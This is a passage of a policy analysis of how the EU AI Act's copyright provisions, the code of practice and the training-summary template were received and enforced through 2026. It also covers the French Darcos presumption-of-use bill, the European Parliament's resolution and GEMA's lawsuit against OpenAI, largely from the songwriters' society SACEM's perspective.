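On 30 July, the coalition rejected the code, the guidelines and the template together. Its *Joint statement by a broad coalition of rightsholders* (IFPI, 2025) lists 40 signatories, from unions of actors and journalists to federations of film producers, book publishers and record companies. Signatories representing songwriters and their publishers include GESAC, CISAC, BIEM, the European Composer and Songwriter Alliance, and the music publishers' bodies ICMP and IMPF.

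SACEM is not on the list, but GESAC and CISAC represented it. The visual artists' society ADAGP was also not on the list, but later endorsed the statement publicly. It wrote in *Cultural sectors dissatisfied with the implementation of the EU AI Act* (2025) that it had taken part through GESAC and another umbrella body, EVA. SACEM does not appear to have published anything similar, and neither SACEM nor GESAC appears to have issued its own statement on the final texts that July.

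The coalition asked the Commission to revisit the three texts and enforce Article 53 "in a meaningful way". It also asked the European Parliament and the member states to challenge the Commission's handling of the process. It argued that the cultural sectors, which it said produced nearly 7% of the EU's GDP and employed almost 17 million people, were "being sold out" to AI companies. It did not cite any specific clause of the code, the guidelines or the template.

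#### Feedback "largely ignored"

The coalition was unfair to the code when it said that the Commission had largely ignored rightsholders' feedback. In response to objections from March, the drafters removed the language of "efforts", made companies publish their opt-out measures and committed them to acting on complaints. They did not meet the objections on third-party datasets, unlisted pirate sites or opt-out signals, and they left out a clear statement that the AI Act's duties apply wherever a company trains its model.

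The complaint applies much better to the template. Rightsholders had asked for far more detail than the January outline offered. The Commission kept the outline's domain thresholds and cut two other fields.

Participants gave similar accounts of the process, though they were on the losing side. The Society of Audiovisual Authors' *Secretary General's Digest* says the society took part in the drafting in good faith, spent a great deal of time on it and found the result "highly disappointing". Nina George of the European Writers' Council alleged that AI companies received the final draft before the member states did. The writers' council offers no document to support her claim, though the Commission had held separate workshops for companies.

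#### A template that is not "sufficient"

The coalition said the template would not provide "sufficient" transparency about most of the copyright works that companies had used. The coalition is right if a sufficient summary must let rightsholders identify their works, because most domains will not be on the template's list and a listed domain does not reveal titles. A French Senate committee reached the same conclusion in April 2026 in *Présomption d'utilisation des contenus culturels par les fournisseurs d'IA*.

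The European Commission argues that a list of works would go beyond the "summary" that Article 53 requires. This is a good reason not to require every title, but a weaker one for leaving out 90% of domains, because a longer list of domain names would still be a summary. The Commission also came close to conceding that rightsholders need this information when it recommended that companies answer questions about unlisted domains.

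#### A "betrayal" of the Act

The coalition argued that the Commission had betrayed the Act's objectives, because both copyright duties in Article 53 were specifically designed to help rightsholders "exercise and enforce their rights". That phrase comes from Recital 107, which concerns only the summary and also protects trade secrets. Lawmakers had therefore written a conflict between enforcement and secrecy into the Act. The Commission mostly resolved it in favour of the companies. This disappointed rightsholders, but it is hard to call it a betrayal, because the Act left the choice open. IMPF (2025), which represents independent music publishers, went further than the joint statement and accused the Commission of "betraying European culture".

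### Replies from Brussels and Paris

The Commission defended the texts in two letters to the French parliament. The first, on 18 August, answered the Senate committee's May opinion on the third draft. The European Commission (2025) called the code a compromise shaped by more than a thousand participants and said the drafters had received the Senate's opinion before they finished the code. It stressed that rightsholders could still go to court over individual infringements, but this does not help songwriters who cannot find out whom to sue.

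In the second letter, on 27 October, the European Commission (2025) told the National Assembly that the template would help rightsholders better understand the sources and types of content used in training. This describes the template accurately, but the Commission was promising much less than help in finding their own works. It also confirmed that the Act's copyright duties apply wherever a company trains its model, the point the coalition had wanted in the code.

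The French Ministry of Culture presented the code as a success for France. It said it had obtained a statement that following the code does not replace compliance with copyright law, and a ban on any training on pirate sites. The third draft had already contained a recital close to that statement. The ministry exaggerated the ban, since the code excludes only sites officially recognised as pirate sites, and only from a company's own crawling. The ministry claimed no concession on the template, in which its own task force had wanted full web addresses.

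Lawyers who commented on the code mostly considered it from the companies' side. Verfassungsblog's *The GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) called it "full of promise" and a straightforward way to start complying, but it was published eight days before the template. Crowell & Moring's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Published* pointed out that companies that sign must still check their policies against each country's copyright law. A law firm's commentary on Mondaq suggested that signing should bring a presumption of compliance with the AI Act, but the code itself states that adherence is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance.

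### AI companies' objections

The technology industry complained that the code was too strict. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade body, called it a disproportionate burden, IPWatchdog reported. The CCIA objected to the complaints procedure, "specific requirements for search engines" and vague processes for developing new opt-out signals. The complaints procedure does create work for companies, and the process for agreeing new signals is vague enough to worry both sides. But the provision on search engines is one of the few in the chapter that only encourage companies to act, so a company can ignore it without breaking the code.

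Meta refused to sign. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainties and went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act", according to Music Business Worldwide's *Creative industries slam EU AI Act implementation as 'betrayal'*. Google agreed to sign but said it would work with the AI Office to keep the code "proportionate". By late October, 27 AI companies and organisations had signed, which the European Commission called a positive signal.

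Meta must still meet both of the AI Act's copyright duties, but it has made none of the code's specific commitments. A songwriter who finds her lyrics in a Meta model's output therefore cannot rely on the code's complaints procedure.

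## Enforcement and the turn to new copyright law, August 2025 to December 2026

The AI Act's copyright duties took effect on 2 August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce them for another year. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers. Providers have until 2 August 2027 to publish summaries for models they released before August 2025. For these older models, the Commission lets them omit information that is unavailable or too burdensome to retrieve, as long as they justify the omission. Companies may therefore disclose least about the models they trained before SACEM's opt-out.

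On 24 August 2026 the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. GRIP's *EU requests leading AI companies to detail security and copyright practices* reports that they went to more than 30 providers and covered security and copyright practices. Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents GPAI providers, describes supervision before August as very cooperative. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, he writes that the AI Office now expects providers either to have signed the code or to comply with its three chapters another way.

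xAI signed only the code's chapter on safety and security, so, like Meta, it has made none of the copyright commitments.

### What companies have published

Nobody keeps an official register of the training summaries, as Maynard points out in *EU AI Act training transparency*, so researchers have had to search for them. In December 2025, Open Future complained in *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* that OpenAI, Google and Mistral had all released major models since August without a meaningful summary.

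The following month *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found four summaries and a Microsoft document that resembled one, but none from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI or xAI. Google and OpenAI told Euractiv that they were still working out what the rules required.

More summaries appeared as enforcement approached. *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), by the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, gives the count for 7 August. The group's undated running list, *GPAI Training Transparency*, has since grown to 80 summaries. It also lists 46 models that still lack a summary the researchers think the Act requires.

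The researchers grade each summary on transparency (whether the information is clear and complete) and usefulness (whether people can find it, understand it and act on it). They check up to 242 points, give more weight to the important ones and convert the scores into letters from A+ to F. Small open projects have generally done better than the largest companies:

| Model | Provider | Transparency | Usefulness |
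|---|---|---|---|
| Pleias 1.0 | Pleias | A | A+ |
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | A | A+ |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | C+ | C |
| Mistral Large 3 | Mistral | C | C |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | C+ | D+ |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 / Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | C | D+ |
| Muse Spark | Meta | C | D+ |
| Midjourney image and video models | Midjourney | D | D+ |

The researchers treat the template's optional fields as mandatory, so a company can get a poor grade without breaching the Act. Even when the grade is good, a songwriter may be unable to trace her work. Bria, an image company, got an A for usefulness for a model trained only on licensed data, which the template covers in very little detail.

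In August the AI Accountability Lab found that no provider had named the specific websites it crawled, although the template asks for the top domains. Most companies named well-known datasets such as Common Crawl but not the version they used, so a songwriter could not tell which copy of the archive to search for her page. Some, including Mistral, did not identify their crawlers, which meant she could not look for them in her server's records either.

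The coalition had complained in July 2025 that the template required too little information. A year later, companies were still not providing everything it required. The AI Office can correct this without changing the template.

### Recognised opt-out signals

The code commits signatories to follow signals other than robots.txt once those signals meet certain conditions, but someone has to decide which ones qualify. Inside Privacy reported in *European Commission launches consultations on the EU AI Act's copyright provisions* that the Commission was consulting on the technical options from 1 December 2025 to 9 January 2026. The Commission was still trying to build a consensus in July 2026, according to its *Suite donnée à la résolution non législative du Parlement européen*, a reply to a resolution on copyright and AI.

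The Commission was also about to finish a study on whether to create a register of opt-outs based on digital fingerprints. A rightsholder would register a work, and a developer could compare the material it had collected with the fingerprints and remove any matches. This would suit SACEM better than robots.txt, because the opt-out would apply to a song on any site. It might work less well for a cover version or a typed copy of the lyrics, which can differ greatly from the registered file.

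### How the presumption of use would work

Even with better summaries and opt-outs, SACEM would still have to prove in court that a company had used a particular song. In December 2025 six French senators, led by Laure Darcos, tabled a bill to make this easier. The bill adopted the presumption of use that SACEM had endorsed in its June letter to the culture minister.

SACEM and 15 other rightsholder organisations (2025) welcomed the bill in *En s'inspirant des travaux du ministère de la Culture*, which SACEM this time signed under its own name. They credited the idea to Alexandra Bensamoun's work for the culture ministry. Two of the bill's sponsors, Catherine Morin-Desailly and Karine Daniel, had also been rapporteurs for the Senate's critical opinion on the code, but the signatories did not say that the July 2025 protest had led to the bill.

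Journal du Net's *La proposition de loi Darcos n'a pas pu être examinée* (2026) quotes the bill's single article. In a civil case, the presumption would apply if an indication from the system's development, deployment or output made the use of a work plausible.

Suppose a chatbot produces several distinctive lines from a SACEM member's song. SACEM sues the company that runs it and shows the judge the output, perhaps with server records showing a visit from the company's crawler. If the judge finds it plausible that the company used the song, the company has to show that it did not, for example by producing its training records. If it cannot, the court treats the use as established.

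The presumption would settle whether the company had used the song, but SACEM would not have won, because the court would still have to decide whether that use was lawful. The company could argue that the text and data mining exception covered the copying, because it had lawful access to the song and copied it before the opt-out of October 2023. It could also argue that the copying took place outside the EU, under another country's law.

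Under the bill, courts would presume that an AI developer had used copyrighted works if there was a plausible indication of it, unless the developer proved otherwise. News reports sometimes make the bill sound more drastic than it is. Music In Africa's *SACEM renews call for French AI copyright bill*, for example, leaves out the need for an indication. The threshold is still low, since the bill requires only one indication, whereas the June 2025 letter referred to a set of them. Much would depend on what judges accepted as plausible.

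### The industry's objections

Satellifacts' *PPL Darcos / IA et droit d'auteur* (2026) reported that Mistral, the leading French AI developer, and AFNUM, a trade body for the digital industry, were still fighting the bill in November 2026. According to Le Fil IA's *IA et droit d'auteur* (2026), an AI-written summary of another outlet's article, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, objected on grounds of technological sovereignty, competitiveness and defence, and preferred a levy. A levy would bring creators money, but without a right to refuse, it would not give SACEM the freedom of contract it had asked for.

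*Présomption d'utilisation* (2026), an opinion piece in Journal du Net, argued that the bill would require companies to prove a negative, which is impossible. This overstates the difficulty for a company that has kept its training data, since it can search the data for the song. If the lyrics turn up, even on an obscure forum page, the presumption was correct. The objection is stronger for older models whose developers have deleted the data, and a rightsholder could always dispute whether a company's records were complete.

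The piece also predicted more lawsuits and harm to French AI. More lawsuits are likely, at least at first, although SACEM and its co-signatories hoped the threat of being sued would push companies to take licences. The presumption would apply to American and Chinese providers as well as French ones, but a French company would find it harder to leave the country. Boero (2026) noted in *Les Français privés de certaines IA ?* that industry groups warned some models might become unavailable in France but did not name any.

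### The bill in the National Assembly

The Senate passed the bill unanimously in April 2026. The National Assembly then failed twice to reach it, both times on a day when a single political group had set the agenda and time was short.

The first attempt to debate the bill was on 11 June, but deputies did not get to it. Two days earlier, Burnod (2026) had reported in *Assemblée nationale / PPL Darcos* that deputies had tabled more than a hundred amendments and would probably not reach the bill.

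SACEM campaigned for the bill at CISAC's 2026 general assembly in Paris, where representatives of other societies held up signs supporting the "Darcos Law". SACEM called the unauthorised use of its members' works to train AI "the greatest plundering of creative and artistic works ever perpetrated". It argued that a French vote would have effects far beyond France.

The Socialist group put the bill on its agenda for 19 November, but by the 17th it had slipped to seventh place, according to Burnod's *PPL Darcos / IA et droit d'auteur* (2026). On the 18th the culture committee adopted a compromise amendment. The far-right Rassemblement National then tabled a series of changes to it. Burnod (2026) described this as an attempt to slow the bill, following an earlier one by Ensemble pour la République, President Macron's party. On the 19th deputies again ran out of time.

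The Assembly has therefore not voted on the presumption. The Senate's unanimous vote did little to help SACEM because opponents in the Assembly could use up the day's debating time.

### The European Parliament's resolution

The European Parliament had meanwhile backed a similar idea in a non-binding resolution adopted on 10 March 2026, *Le droit d'auteur et l'intelligence artificielle générative* (2026). Parliament called existing copyright law insufficient for licensing works to generative AI and asked for an additional legal framework.

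Parliament was less critical of the code than the coalition had been. It welcomed the direction of the copyright chapter but said gaps remained, and called for regular revisions of the code, the guidelines and the template. It urged signatories to publish their copyright policies and to offer rightsholders a complaints procedure with time limits and an effective remedy. It also praised the chapter's commitments on documenting datasets, although none of the chapter's five measures contains such a commitment.

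The resolution's recitals on transparency go further than its requests. One recital calls for a list of every protected item used in training and says that information about other people's content cannot be a trade secret. In the corresponding request, the resolution asks the Commission to propose transparency and source documentation and to keep improving the template. It also asks for detailed crawling records, with due regard for trade secrets.

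Another recital supports a rebuttable presumption of use. Under the French Darcos bill, the presumption applies when the rightsholder produces an indication that the company used the work. Under Parliament's version, a company that failed to be fully transparent would, under certain conditions, face the presumption for any work concerned. If it lost in court on that basis, it would also pay the rightsholder's reasonable costs. This would give companies a stronger reason to disclose their data, but it would require a clear definition of full transparency, which the EU does not have.

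Parliament suggested that the EU's intellectual property office, EUIPO, could manage a list of opt-outs. It insisted that any new system keep earlier opt-outs valid, which would protect SACEM's 2023 declaration. Parliament also asked the Commission to help set up voluntary collective licences for each sector, in consultation with collecting societies.

### The Commission's reply

The European Commission replied in July 2026 that it was preparing a review of the 2019 copyright directive, which would include whether the text and data mining exception was still appropriate. It said it would consider further measures to help rightsholders license their works, obtain the information they needed and enforce their rights. It did not commit to a presumption of use.

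The Commission called the code a flexible instrument that it expected to update, and said it would review the template if experience showed a need, but it did not promise to change either. It again pointed rightsholders to the voluntary system under which they can ask a company about works on particular domains.

The EU's Court of Justice may settle part of the argument first, in a pending case (C-250/25) on the rights of press publishers and the scope of the exception. If the court ruled that the exception does not cover training generative AI, SACEM's opt-out would matter much less, because developers would need permission anyway.

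The Commission opened a consultation on copyright on 29 September 2026, and in December thirteen member states called for a revision of copyright law. Their call adds political pressure, but the legislative process cannot start until the Commission proposes a text.

### GEMA's case against OpenAI

GEMA, SACEM's German counterpart, had already shown that a collecting society could win in court without the template or a new presumption. On 11 November 2025 a regional court in Munich ruled largely in GEMA's favour in a case about the lyrics of nine well-known German songs, which ChatGPT had reproduced in response to simple prompts.

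The court held that OpenAI's models had memorised the lyrics and that the stored version was a copy under copyright law. It found that the text and data mining exception did not cover this copy because it went beyond analysis. The court also held OpenAI, rather than the user who typed the prompt, responsible for the output. The judgment was open to appeal.

GEMA could use the chatbot's output as evidence, so it did not need a list of training data. This approach works best for famous songs, which tend to appear on many websites and which models are more likely to memorise. A composer whose lyrics appear on one small site may never get a chatbot to repeat them. Filters that block lyrics would also remove this evidence.

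GEMA has also sued Suno, whose system generates music. This case matters more directly to composers because a model can imitate a melody without producing any text for a court to compare. The court had not yet ruled when Music In Africa reported on SACEM's campaign in 2026.

### Licensing

For SACEM, proof is mainly a way to get companies to negotiate. According to the December 2025 statement, the bill should above all help build a licensing market, through individual agreements or voluntary collective management. SACEM was therefore prepared to allow this use of its members' works, but wanted bargaining power over it.

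In 2026 the French commission that oversees collecting societies advised SACEM and six other societies to agree on common principles for their first AI licences. Coordination is practical because a developer who wants to train on a recording needs the rights of the performers and the record company as well as SACEM's. If each society negotiated on different terms, the developer might struggle to clear the recording, or might settle with the cheapest society and use that price to bargain down the others.

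SACEM would also have to divide the money among its members. If it did not know which songs a company had used, it would have to rely on a substitute such as streaming figures, which would favour songs that are already popular. It could avoid this by requiring the company to list the works it used as a condition of the licence. The template does not require such a list, and SACEM would get it only from companies willing to sign.
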